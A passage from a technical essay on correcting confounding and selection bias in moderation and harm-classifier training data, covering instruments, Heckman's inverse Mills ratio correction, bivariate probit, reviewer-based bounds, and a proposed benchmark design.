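Their instruments are much less convincing. A person's searches reflect the same tastes that lead them to click, so searches are unlikely to be independent of the hidden factor. User features have the same problem. So would a safety log if someone's earlier searches were used as an instrument for their prompt, because a harmful purpose could be behind both. The fitted part of the embedding would then contain the confounding that the method is supposed to remove. Instruments are seldom used in recommendation because few variables meet the conditions, according to the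 2023 survey.

Both surveys describe a more credible design that uses a surge of direct traffic to one product to estimate how many clicks a recommendation generates. The surge changes only one number, exposure to the product, so there is no rank problem. A randomised assistant version is closer to this surge than to a search history, but it has to change 768 numbers.

### When the labelling changes instead of the text

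*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) uses environments in which the relation between text and label changes, even if the texts stay the same. For example, a platform might show labellers the account history in some months but not in others. The text has the same effect on the grade in both periods, but the hidden factor has more influence in one of them.

The analyst first predicts the label from the text separately in each environment, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Schur and colleagues call this difference the *contrast*. Because the text's own effect cancels, the contrast shows how the confounding varies with the text. Finally, the analyst regresses the label on the text, adjusting for the contrast and the environment.

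For this to recover the text's effect, the contrast must fully determine the confounding, which the analyst can't confirm from the data. It does so if at least one environment is free of confounding, even if the analyst doesn't know which one. The text's effect must also be linear. The text must still vary in every direction after the adjustment, which the analyst can check.

That last condition fails in the one-feature example. The average grade is 1.5X with the account history visible and X without it. The contrast is 0.5X, so adjusting for it leaves no variation in X. An embedding leaves far more variation, since two environments give a contrast of one number per text, and the 768 features can still vary when that number is held fixed. But if the contrast is a weighted sum of the features, the effect in that one direction still can't be recovered. The method therefore needs the hidden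 factor's relation to the text to be nonlinear, or at least not to line up with a fixed direction.

Estimation error is also a problem, because if the true contrast is zero but the estimate is a tiny multiple of some feature, adjusting for it removes that feature completely. Schur and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the contrast in proportion to its uncertainty, and prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true effect as the sample grows, under further technical conditions. They describe their approach as complementary to methods such as the boosted control function. Their approach may be the more promising of the two for a platform whose assistant versions barely change the text but whose labelling procedure has changed several times.

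## Labels that exist only for reviewed content

The examples so far have assumed that every text in the log has a label, but many moderation logs have labels only for content that a user reported or a filter flagged. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 messages with the same wording, and 100 of them are harmful for a reason the wording doesn't show, such as an earlier threat from the sender. Recipients report 50 of the harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Reviewers read the 95 reported messages and label every one correctly. A classifier trained on their labels will learn that this wording is harmful 53% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

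The recipients knew something not recorded in the log that both prompted their reports and predicted harm. Economists call this *selection on unobservables*. Stata (2015) gives the example of job satisfaction in a sample that includes unemployed people. Hidden factors that affect how satisfied someone is at work may also affect whether they have a job, in which case an ordinary probit gives inconsistent estimates.

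Selection on the recorded text is less serious. If a filter picks messages by their wording alone, then among messages with the same wording, being picked is unrelated to harm, so a flexible classifier can still learn the right rate of harm for any wording that the filter sometimes picks. OpenAI selects high-scoring and borderline texts for its annotators in this way, provided the score depends only on text that the new classifier also receives. A filter that uses account history doesn't meet this condition unless the history is also an input to the classifier.

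### The inverse Mills ratio

Heckman published a correction for this problem in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), six years before his paper with Robb on control functions. The correction treats the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of the regression, and it estimates that variable from the decision to review.

Let r be the *review index*, the part of the decision to review a message that recorded data can predict, and let V be the hidden part. A message gets a review when r + V > 0. V is standard normal, so the chance of review is Φ(r). The severity grade is Y = f0(X) + U, as before. Suppose U also has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with V, so the control function is E[U | V] = 0.5V.

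With a continuous input, the first stage gave V exactly. A yes-or-no decision shows only that V was above −r, so Heckman's method uses the average of V over that range:

E[V | V > −r] = φ(r) / Φ(r)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. The right-hand side is the *inverse Mills ratio*, and the term to add for a reviewed message is 0.5 times this ratio. In general, the multiplier is the correlation times the standard deviation of U. In the lecture slides *Econometrics I*, Greene also presents the correction as a control function, with the ratio as a prediction of the hidden part of selection.

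| Review index | Share reviewed | Inverse Mills ratio | Average U, reviewed | Average U, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.76 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| +1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.76 |

A message that looks bad gets reviewed whether or not some hidden factor also makes it suspicious, but an innocent-looking message rarely gets reviewed without one. The hidden factor is therefore large among the few innocent-looking messages that are reviewed.

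Suppose X measures how bad the text looks, with f0(X) = X and r = X. A flexible classifier trained only on reviewed messages will predict −1 + 0.76 = −0.24 at X = −1, where the average over all messages is −1. At X = 1, it will predict 1.14 instead of 1. Its predictions are too high at every X, and the error is largest for the innocent-looking messages that make up most real traffic. The difference between the predictions at X = −1 and X = 1 is 1.38 points instead of 2. For unreviewed messages, the predictions are about 0.9 points too high at both values of X.

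The classifier can also learn effects that don't exist. If a keyword has nothing to do with harm but raises the review index from −1 to 1, reviewed messages with the keyword will have grades 0.62 points lower on average than reviewed messages without it, so the classifier will treat the keyword as a sign of safety.

The correction has three steps:

1. Fit a probit for whether each message got a review, using all messages.
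2. Compute the inverse Mills ratio for each reviewed message.
3. Regress the grade on X and the ratio, using reviewed messages only.

To predict grades for all traffic, the developer then drops the ratio term and keeps f0. If the classifier will only score messages that were selected for review in the same way, −0.24 is the right prediction at X = −1, and the correction would make it worse. The standard errors must account for the fact that the ratio is estimated, as they did for an estimated residual.

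The log must also keep the messages that nobody reviewed, because the probit is fitted to both reviewed and unreviewed messages. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) distinguishes this setting from ordinary covariate shift on similar grounds. Its method requires the features of the training cases whose labels are missing, but no data from deployment. A platform that deletes unreported messages after a few days may be unable to correct its labels.

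### Why a logistic classifier needs a different correction

Greene's slides warn against adding the ratio as one more input to a logistic or probit classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, because the average outcome in a nonlinear model is not the usual formula plus a ratio term. With an S-shaped curve, the average outcome depends on the whole distribution of U, and selection changes that distribution's shape as well as its average. At a review index of −1, for example, the variance of U among reviewed messages falls from 1 to 0.80.

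Suppose a message is harmful when −2 + U > 0, which is true of 2.3% of messages. The platform reviews 16% of all messages under one policy and 84% under another.

| | 16% reviewed | 84% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate among all messages | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Harm rate among reviewed messages | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Rate from adding 0.76 or 0.14 inside the probit | 10.8% | 3.2% |

If the developer fits the ratio's coefficient freely, the probit can match both observed rates, but its estimate for all messages is then 2.0%. With a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 1.7%. More data won't remove this error, though it isn't huge in this example.

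The *bivariate probit* avoids the approximation by modelling review and harm together. Let a be the sum inside the harm probit, −2 in this example, and let Φ₂ be the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below given values. Each message then contributes one of three probabilities:

- not reviewed: Φ(−r)
- reviewed and harmful: Φ₂(a, r; ρ)
- reviewed and harmless: Φ₂(−a, r; −ρ)

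The developer chooses the coefficients and the correlation ρ that make the whole log most likely. With the two policies above, this recovers the 2.3% and the correlation of 0.5. Stata's *heckprobit* fits this kind of model, which Van de Ven and Van Praag introduced in 1981.

The correlation can be hard to estimate precisely. Greene's slides apply the model to 753 married women, with employment as the selection and full-time work as the outcome. The estimated correlation is −0.84 with a standard error of 0.25, so the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.35 and nearly −1. The model also assumes that the hidden factors are jointly normal, although Greene lists copulas and semiparametric methods as alternatives.

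### Filling in the missing labels

*A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of the joint model that Greene devised for nonlinear outcomes. The label's probability follows a logistic curve that includes a normal noise term, which is correlated with the noise in a probit model of selection. Because the noise is unobserved, the method averages the likelihood over random draws of the noise, using 200 per case in the paper's experiments.

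Mai and colleagues object that cases without labels, which help to estimate the selection equation, have no direct influence on the coefficients that predict the label. To include these cases, their algorithm, BiasCorr, trains one classifier on the labelled cases and uses it to guess a "pseudolabel" for each of the others. A second classifier estimates how likely each unlabelled case was to have had a label, and BiasCorr gives all of them the average of these estimates in place of the zero that marks a case as unlabelled. It then fits the joint model to the completed data.

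They tested it on three public datasets, hiding some of the training labels by a simple rule:

- *Adult* has 45,222 people from census data, and the task is to predict whether they work for the government or privately. The rule hid the labels of everyone with 12 years of education or less, about 75% of the training set.
- *German* has 1,000 people with good or bad credit risk. The rule hid the labels of those employed for a year or less, 23%.
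- *Drug* has 1,885 survey respondents, and the task is to predict their use of benzodiazepines. The rule hid the labels of those with high scores on one personality measure, 65%.

Accuracy on test data, in per cent, was as follows.

| Method | Adult | German | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all labels | 86.6 | 72.7 | 69.1 |
| Logistic regression, remaining labels | 62.4 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
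| Greene's method | 62.9 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| BiasCorr, range of four versions | 69.8–85.8 | 71.0–71.6 | 67.4–69.2 |

BiasCorr did better than both alternatives in every comparison. The largest gain was on the Adult dataset, and only when a neural network supplied the pseudolabels. That gain may be less impressive than it looks. About 14% of the people in Adult work for the government, so if the self-employed count as private, always answering "private" would also score about 86%.

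A bigger concern for moderation is that each rule used a recorded feature, such as years of education. The experiments therefore tested what happens when labels are missing from one region of the data, but not when an unrecorded factor determines which examples get labels. Pseudolabels could do harm in that case. In the opening example, a classifier trained on the 95 reported messages would estimate that the wording is more likely harmful than not, so it would mark all 905 unreported messages as harmful, when only 50 of them are.

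Mai and colleagues also prove that their loss function is less biased than Greene's if the selection model is accurate and the share of missing labels exceeds a threshold. The threshold is close to 50% when reviews are rare, so most moderation logs would easily exceed it. But an accurate selection model is hard to obtain when the reasons for review are hidden.

### Something that changes review but not harm

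Suppose the platform had only the policy that reviews 16% of messages. The 8.4% harm rate among reviewed messages could equally mean that 2.3% of all messages are harmful and the correlation is 0.5, or that 8.4% are harmful and the correlation is zero. To tell these apart, the developer needs a recorded variable that changes the chance of review but has no effect on harm. This variable works like an instrument for the text, except that it affects the decision to review rather than the text.

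In principle, the curvature of the inverse Mills ratio can separate the two explanations without such a variable. But Mai and Wu (2023) point out in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* that the ratio is close to a straight line over a wide range, which makes it hard to distinguish from the features themselves in a regression. In the example with r = X, if X is standard normal, the correlation between X and the ratio is −0.96 among reviewed messages. This makes the standard error of the slope about 3.5 times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. The problem is worse for a flexible classifier, which can absorb the ratio into f0 because the ratio is just another function of the text. Mai and Wu also cite a simulation in which ordinary least squares on the selected data outperformed Heckman-style methods that had no valid variable of this kind.

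Their own proposal automatically searches for a set of features based on how well the resulting model fits and whether the estimated correlation falls in a range the user considers plausible. I would be wary of using this on a safety log, because a good fit to the reviewed messages doesn't establish that an excluded feature has no effect on harm.

Search engine logs have a similar gap, since users can't click on results they never see. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted Heckman's method to these logs in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*. A probit predicts whether the system showed a document, and a linear model then predicts clicks from the document's features and the inverse Mills ratio. They tested the method on Yahoo search data with real relevance judgments but simulated clicks, and limited users to between 1 and 30 results.

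When users had no more than a moderate preference for the top results, the method ranked documents better than a standard correction that reweights clicks by position. When that preference was strong, the standard correction did better, so Ovaisi and colleagues also combined the two rankings. *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that correcting position bias and selection bias separately can still leave a biased ranking, and it models both in one likelihood.

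The probit in Ovaisi and colleagues' experiments used the same features as the click model and had no variable that affected only which documents the system showed. The simulated search engine also used those features to choose its results, so there was little hidden selection to correct. The inverse Mills ratio may have helped mainly by letting a linear model fit a curve. Their final scores also included the ratio term, although Heckman's model leaves it out when predicting for all documents.

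### Audits, thresholds and random assignment

A moderation platform can create the missing variation itself by randomly assigning messages to the two policies. Suppose the policies have review indices of −1 and 1, and the average grades for the same text are 0.76 and 0.14. The inverse Mills ratios are 1.53 and 0.29. The grades differ by 0.62 and the ratios by 1.24, so the coefficient is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 times the ratio from either average gives zero, which is the true average grade for that text.

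Random audits are simpler still. If the platform sends reviewers a random sample of all messages, the labels have no selection bias, so the developer can use them without Heckman's correction. But harmful messages are rare, so even a large sample contains few of them.

The platform can learn more from the same number of audits by auditing suspicious messages more often, as long as it selects among them at random. For example, it could audit 10% of messages with high scores and 0.1% of the rest, then weight the audited labels by 10 and 1,000 respectively. The log has to record which reviews were audits, because an audited message and a reported one carry different information even when their text is the same.

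A change in a filter's threshold provides similar information for a narrower range of texts. Suppose a platform lowers the score above which its filter flags messages from 0.8 to 0.6. Messages between the two thresholds used to get a label only if somebody reported them, but now they all get one. The developer can compare the new harm rate in that band with the old rate among reported messages. This comparison gives no direct evidence about messages below 0.6, which probably include most of the traffic. It also requires that the traffic and the labelling rules stayed the same, so it should cover only a short period around the change. If the platform lowered the threshold because of a wave of abuse, the change is not a valid source of variation.

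Platforms can also randomly assign messages to screeners, who decide which ones need a full review. Differences in the screeners' strictness can then serve as an instrument for whether a message gets a label, although the strictness of the person who writes the label isn't a valid instrument for the text. A different person should write the label without knowing who referred the message. If the same person does both jobs, a strict reviewer may refer more messages and also judge them more harshly.

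### What several reviewers can identify

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what random assignment can and cannot determine. Their examples come from bail, lending and hiring. In lending, for instance, an officer must approve a loan before the bank can learn whether the applicant repays, and another officer might have decided differently.

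In an invented moderation example, two reviewers, A and B, each get 100 messages with the same text. A sends 20 for labelling, and 10 turn out to be harmful. B sends 60, and 22 turn out to be harmful. Of the 80 labelled messages, 40% are harmful.

For each text, Chen and colleagues' formula for the true harm rate is

P(harmful) = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where D is 1 if the message got a label, Y is 1 if that label was "harmful", and Z is the reviewer. With two reviewers, this is the harm rate among the extra messages that B sent: (22 − 10)/(60 − 20), or 30%.

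This answer requires more than random assignment. The extra 40 messages must also be typical of all messages with that text, as they would be if B used the hidden information just as A did and then added some messages at random. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right only if the differences between reviewers are uncorrelated with the hidden part of harm, a condition they consider too strong for many applications. I think it would often fail in moderation. If both reviewers send the most suspicious messages first, B's extra messages are worse than the ones neither would send, so 30% is too high.

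Without the condition, the data only set bounds on the true rate. B found 22 harmful messages in 100, so the rate is at least 22%. If all 40 messages that B didn't send were also harmful, it would be 62%, which is the upper bound. A's figures give wider bounds of 10% and 90%. Random assignment means that both sets of bounds apply to the same population, so the developer can keep the tighter bound on each side, which puts the true rate between 22% and 62%. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower bounds are possible without further assumptions. A bivariate probit fitted to the same four numbers gives a single estimate of 28%, but only by assuming normality, which can't be tested with two reviewers.

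A classifier can still decide from the bounds by limiting the worst possible mistake. If the true rate is 62%, calling the text harmless gives 24 percentage points more errors than calling it harmful (62% against 38%). If the true rate is 22%, calling it harmful gives 56 points more errors. Chen and colleagues' method would therefore classify the text as harmless and give this example a weight proportional to the difference between 56 and 24. A platform that considers a missed threat worse than a false alarm would have to count missed threats more heavily in this calculation.

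A test of the method used 10,459 home loans with known repayment records. Ten simulated officers, assigned at random, decided which records to reveal, based partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. Reweighting the revealed records by their recorded features did no better than ordinary training on them. The classifier based on bounds was more accurate than both, and its advantage grew as the hidden variable influenced the officers more. It also beat the classifier based on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula uses a ratio of two estimated covariances, which is unstable.

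On simulated data with three classes, the two approaches were almost equally accurate when the condition held, at 60.1% for the formula and 60.7% for the bounds. In one setting where the condition failed and Chen and colleagues added heavy noise to the estimated probabilities, accuracy fell to 43.9% for the formula and 53.3% for the bounds. They simulated the decision-makers in all these tests and assigned them at random, so the gains may not carry over to a platform whose reviewers choose their own cases.

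## Combining the log with a small randomised sample

A developer who can randomise can either use a randomised assistant version as an instrument to correct the log through a first stage, or collect a small set of labels in which the hidden factor is unrelated to the text.

In the worked example with severity grades, X = Z + V and Y = X + V + e, and V affects the grade because labellers see the account history. The developer could show labellers each reply next to the history of a randomly chosen other user. The history would then be unrelated to the reply, so an ordinary regression of the new grades on X would give the true slope of 1. (In the HH-RLHF experiment, mismatched examples of this sort made the models more accurate.)

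| | Random version as an instrument | Labels with shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Users get different versions, but ordinary labels are enough | Extra labels, in a separate labelling task |
| Main assumptions | The version affects the label only through the text, and the first-stage model is right | Labellers treat a shuffled history like a real one |
| What it identifies | The text's effect in the directions that the versions move it, and each user's V | The text's average effect for any kind of text in the sample, but not V |
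| Standard error of the slope with 10,000 labels | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| The same, if one unit of Z moves X by only 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

With the weak instrument in the last row, one shuffled label is about as useful as a hundred ordinary ones. Shuffled labels also avoid the rank problem, since they don't depend on the versions changing the text. But shuffling is impossible when users report harm from their own conversations, because the hidden factor is in the labeller's own mind. In that case the developer can only randomise what the user receives.

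### Chance variation in ordinary replies

Most chatbots already randomise their replies to some extent, because they sample their words. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each logged reply as an experiment on one person. The platform records a second reply the user could have received, along with the ratio of the two replies' probabilities. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the platform can rerun the saved prompt several times and count how often the replies have the feature of interest.

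Suppose the feature is step-by-step instructions. A log has 100 prompts from hostile users, which produce instructions 80% of the time, and 100 from other users, which produce them 20% of the time. When the user isn't hostile and the reply has no instructions, harm follows 5% of the time. Instructions add 20 percentage points and hostility adds 50. Across the whole log, harm then follows 65% of replies with instructions and 15% of those without, a gap of 50 points. If the developer compares only prompts that are equally likely to produce instructions, the harm rates with and without instructions are 75% and 55% for the prompts that produce them 80% of the time, and 25% and 5% for those that produce them 20% of the time. The gap is the correct 20 points in both groups. The log doesn't have to record who was hostile, because hostility could affect the reply only through the prompt.

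Generating a second reply doubles the cost of calling the model, but the platform can do this later and only for a sample of prompts. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany instructions in that model's replies. Prompts that the model always refuses contribute nothing to the estimate, and these may be the prompts a safety team cares about most.

### A log, an experiment and a simulator

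Jin and Syrgkanis also rerun saved prompts, but their aim is to find out how well each of several language models would serve a population of users. They combine three sources:

- a large log in which users chose their own model and scored its output
- a small experiment that assigns models at random
- a simulator that reruns any model on a saved prompt

Suppose one model writes brief summaries and another writes detailed ones. Half of all readers prefer brevity, and rate brief summaries 0.9 and detailed ones 0.6. The other half rate brief summaries 0.4 and detailed ones 0.8. If each group picks its preferred model 80% of the time, the brief model has the higher average rating in the log (0.80 against 0.76), even though the detailed model has the higher average across all readers (0.70 against 0.65).

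| | Brief model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the log | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Average score over all readers | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to recover the second row. For a prompt p and a model a, the average score is

q(p, a) = E[r(p, M)]

where M is an output that the simulator draws from model a, and r(p, m) is the average score that output m gets in the experiment. Random assignment makes the model unrelated to the reader's tastes. The model responds only to the prompt, so its output is unrelated to those tastes too. The readers who scored a particular output in the experiment are therefore typical of all readers with that prompt, and r is free of self-selection. The simulator shows which outputs each model produces, which completes the formula without using the log.

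The log can reduce variance. Twenty randomised scores are too few to learn how scores depend on wording, but thousands of logged scores may show a rough pattern that the experiment can then correct. The log can't replace the experiment, because its averages would be the same if every reader gave brief summaries 0.80 and detailed ones 0.76.

The theorem also requires that readers score outputs in the experiment as they would in normal use, and that the experiment's prompts represent the target population. The simulator must reproduce the deployed models and must not produce kinds of output that never appeared in the experiment.

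Conversations with several turns violate the assumption that the hidden factor doesn't affect the output once we know the prompt and the model, because the user's follow-up messages shape later output. This is why the uncorrected slope in the worked example was wrong even though the platform assigned versions at random. Comparing the versions' average grades would still be fair, but to learn the effect of the text itself, the developer would have to use the version as an instrument or collect shuffled labels. Treating the whole conversation so far as the prompt restores the assumption, but only for the next reply.

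### Recommending a summariser

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six estimation methods on 48 difficult news articles, each with summaries from 20 systems. A language model had scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted these qualities differently. They built the log and the experiment by resampling this pool. The type of user influenced the choice of system in the log, but the choice was random in the experiment.

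Each method recommended a system for each held-out article. *Regret* is how far the recommended summary's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average regrets over 30 repetitions for five of the methods, by number of logged records and randomised labels.

| Method | Use of the log | 2,000 logged, 20 random | 2,000 logged, 200 random | 20,000 logged, 20 random | 20,000 logged, 200 random |
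|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | Trains the whole model | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Pooled | Trains the model jointly with the experiment | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Corrected log | Trains a model that the experiment then corrects | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Compressed features | Supplies a short summary of the text's features | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

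With 2,000 logged records, the experiment-only method's regret falls from 0.0170 with 20 randomised labels to 0.0121 with 200, while the best log-based method stays at 0.0128. So the log seems to help when there are very few randomised labels, but to stop helping somewhere below 200.

These differences are small relative to the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, but its regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 in runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in runs with the larger one. That gap can only come from resampling, and it is about as large as the log's apparent advantage. Each repetition had only about ten test articles. The experiment-only method's lead of 0.0007 with 200 labels could easily be chance.

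The log-only method also did surprisingly well, which suggests that the planted confounding did little damage under this scoring rule. Under a second rule, each user type cared almost entirely about its favourite quality, with a steep reward for very high scores. Average regret then rose to 0.038 for the experiment-only method, 0.042 for pooling and 0.048 for the log-only method. Confounding probably matters more when users' tastes differ more sharply, although the second rule also made the task harder in other ways.

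Pooling did best over all 48 combinations of data size, confounding strength and scoring rule. Its regret was on average 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log-only method and 8.8% for the experiment-only method. The compressed-features method had the highest regret, at 77.6% above the best, but it gave the most accurate estimates of each system's average score, with a typical error of 0.020 against 0.048 for the log-only method. A developer who wants to know how harmful a model's replies are on average may therefore need a different method from one who has to judge individual replies.

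### Choosing a code fix

The second benchmark used software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming problems. Each issue had one stored patch from each of several coding agents. The log had 2,000 records and the experiment had 100 labels. Each patch's score depended on whether it fixed the problem and on its size, locality and focus on the issue. Jin and Syrgkanis varied the weight given to fixing the problem.

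When it counted for nothing, the compressed-features method beat the best log-based method by 0.0039. The two were about equal at a weight of 0.25, and at full weight the compressed-features method was worse by 0.0415. Its features described the patch's appearance, and explained 35% of the variation in the score at zero weight but only 8% at full weight. Most other differences between the leading methods were tiny. (The main text gives the number of repetitions as 30 and the appendix as 10.)

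A safety team could make the same mistake by compressing text into the features that best predict users' ratings, which could discard the few details that make a reply dangerous. But both benchmarks used constructed logs and tested the choice of a model or patch, not harm detection. They show how these estimators can behave, but not which one would suit a moderation log.

### When the log is worth adding

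The pooling method comes from *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It fits one model to both the log and the experiment, and chooses the log's weight by checking how well the result predicts a held-out part of the experiment. The error shrinks in proportion to the size of the experiment, however biased the log is. In their simulations, pooling reduced the mean squared error by 10% to 35% when the log's bias was about 0.8 times the experiment's standard error. Pooling made no difference at 1.2 times the standard error, and at twice the standard error it made the estimate worse by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

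In the worked example, the log's slope is off by 0.5, and n shuffled labels give a standard error of 1/√n. The bias therefore reaches 1.2 standard errors, where pooling stops helping, at about six labels. If the slope were off by 0.05, pooling would help up to about 580 labels. A developer who suspects strong confounding should therefore expect the log to add very little to even a small experiment.

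Sometimes the experiment ends before the outcome that matters can be observed. A reviewer can grade a reply today, but confirmed harm may take months to emerge. For such cases, Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020) use a control function whose residual comes from an experiment, in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*. In their example, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.181 in a randomised trial. In New York's school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth grade.

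If the two populations are comparable, the New York pupils in small classes would have scored 0.268 lower in third grade even without small classes. The method subtracts the trial's effect from the third-grade scores of only the New York pupils in small classes, then includes every New York pupil's resulting score in the eighth-grade regression as the residual. If each point of this residual predicts d points in eighth grade, the corrected effect is −0.183 + 0.268d, which is positive when d exceeds 0.68. The full analysis gives a positive effect.

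The key assumption, *latent unconfoundedness*, is that the early outcome captures the hidden factors that bias the later comparison. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) contrasts it with *surrogacy*, under which the treatment adds no information about the later outcome once we know the early one. On a platform, a brief experiment could measure how each assistant version changes reviewers' grades, and we could use the log to link those grades to later harm. The correction would fail for a patient attacker who prefers the detailed version but whose conversations look innocent to reviewers.

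### Evidence from harm classifiers

No published study appears to have tested a control function on a toxicity, harm or guard classifier. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) applies the method to records of AI use, but it studies which players ask for AI feedback on their games.

Researchers have tried two other corrections on text, neither of which needs an instrument. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal, 2023) estimates how much a feature affects the label and pulls the classifier's learned effect towards that estimate. On toxicity data and film reviews, this improved accuracy overall and on texts that break the usual pattern. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) uses a second classifier to predict the hidden factor, then adjusts for that classifier's error rate.

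*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) is a closer example of combining cheap labels with trusted ones. It used toxicity scores from a model trained on Wikipedia comments, along with human labels for comments on news sites, to estimate how mentions of identity groups relate to toxicity. A standard method of combining the two gave wider confidence intervals than using the human labels alone, because the scores were poorly calibrated on the new comments. Adding cheap labels can therefore make an estimate less precise as well as biased.

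### A proposed test

Nobody has yet carried out the following design. It would compare the methods on real harm texts, with a hidden factor whose strength the researchers know.

1. **Texts.** Take prompts from AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, the datasets used in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) to train guard models.
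2. **Instrument.** Assign each prompt at random to one of 13 assistant versions. Nine combine three levels of detail with three levels of warnings. The other four are about twice as extreme on both and appear only in deployment.
3. **Confounder.** Have a language model play the user, who either accepts the first reply or presses for more. Reviewers grade the finished text without knowing which. The researchers then add zero, half a point or one point to the grades of persistent users, and call a text harmful above a fixed grade.
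4. **Samples.** Generate about 50,000 conversations, covering every version and both kinds of user. Draw the training log and the deployment sets from this pool in different proportions, with no prompt in both.

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) is a partial template for the proposed test. It introduced a correlation between toxicity and mentions of identity groups, controlled its strength by switching labels, and reversed it at test time. The proposed test adds an instrument and uses milder changes.

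| Set | Assistant versions | Persistent users |
|---|---|---|
| Training log and unshifted set | The nine ordinary versions | 20% |
| Instrument shift | The four extreme versions | 20% |
| Confounder shift | The nine ordinary versions | 50% |
| Both | The four extreme versions | 50% |

Four classifiers would use the same text embedding, the same scores for detail and warnings, and the same learning algorithm with equal tuning:

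- The *uncorrected* classifier learns directly from the log.
- The *residual-corrected* classifier adds the first-stage residuals of the two scores, then averages over them. The versions can't identify a correction for the whole embedding, so this classifier has to assume that those two residuals capture all the confounding.
- The *boosted* classifier uses the boosted control function, which keeps whatever the unmoved parts of the text reveal about the user.
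- The *randomised-label* classifier learns from 500 or 5,000 texts, with the extra points for persistence shuffled between conversations.

A variant of the second classifier could also use the residuals at deployment, for platforms that still record the version.

To check calibration, the researchers would sort predictions into ten groups and compare each group's average prediction with its actual harm rate. To measure missed harm, they would set each classifier's cut-off so that it flags 1% of harmless texts, then calculate the share of harmful texts that score below it. Xin and colleagues also report missed harm as a share of all texts, but that figure rises whenever harm becomes more common, even if the classifier is no worse. With 1,000 harmful texts in a set and a miss rate of 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

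Even if the correction works, it may barely change how much harm the classifier misses at a newly set cut-off. In the earlier example where the danger of the topic is a second feature, when the standard deviation of Z rises to 3, the score's correlation with the underlying severity is 0.932 without the correction and 0.934 with it. The researchers should therefore also report misses and false alarms at the cut-off chosen on the training log, where poor calibration would matter in practice.

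Researchers should score every classifier twice, once against labels that include the extra points for persistence and once against the reviewers' original grades. The first score is appropriate if the hidden factor is real information about harm, and the second if it is labelling error. When the planted effect is zero, the two sets of labels are the same, so any loss in performance from the correction comes from having to estimate it.

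In theory, the uncorrected classifier should do best on the unshifted set if the extra points count as real harm. The corrected ones should do better under a large instrument shift and worse under a confounder shift. When both shift, which does better depends on the sizes of the shifts. In the worked example, if the standard deviation of Z rises to 3 and the mean of V rises by 2, the mean squared error is 4.5 for the uncorrected predictor and 6 for the structural one. The randomised-label classifier should also be vulnerable to a confounder shift, because shuffling also recovers the average effect of the text under the old mix of users. A random audit of the new traffic would detect the change.

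The residual correction would be worth using if it clearly improved calibration under the instrument shift, did little harm on the unshifted set, and matched a classifier trained on thousands of randomised labels. If 500 shuffled labels did just as well, buying them would be simpler and require fewer assumptions.
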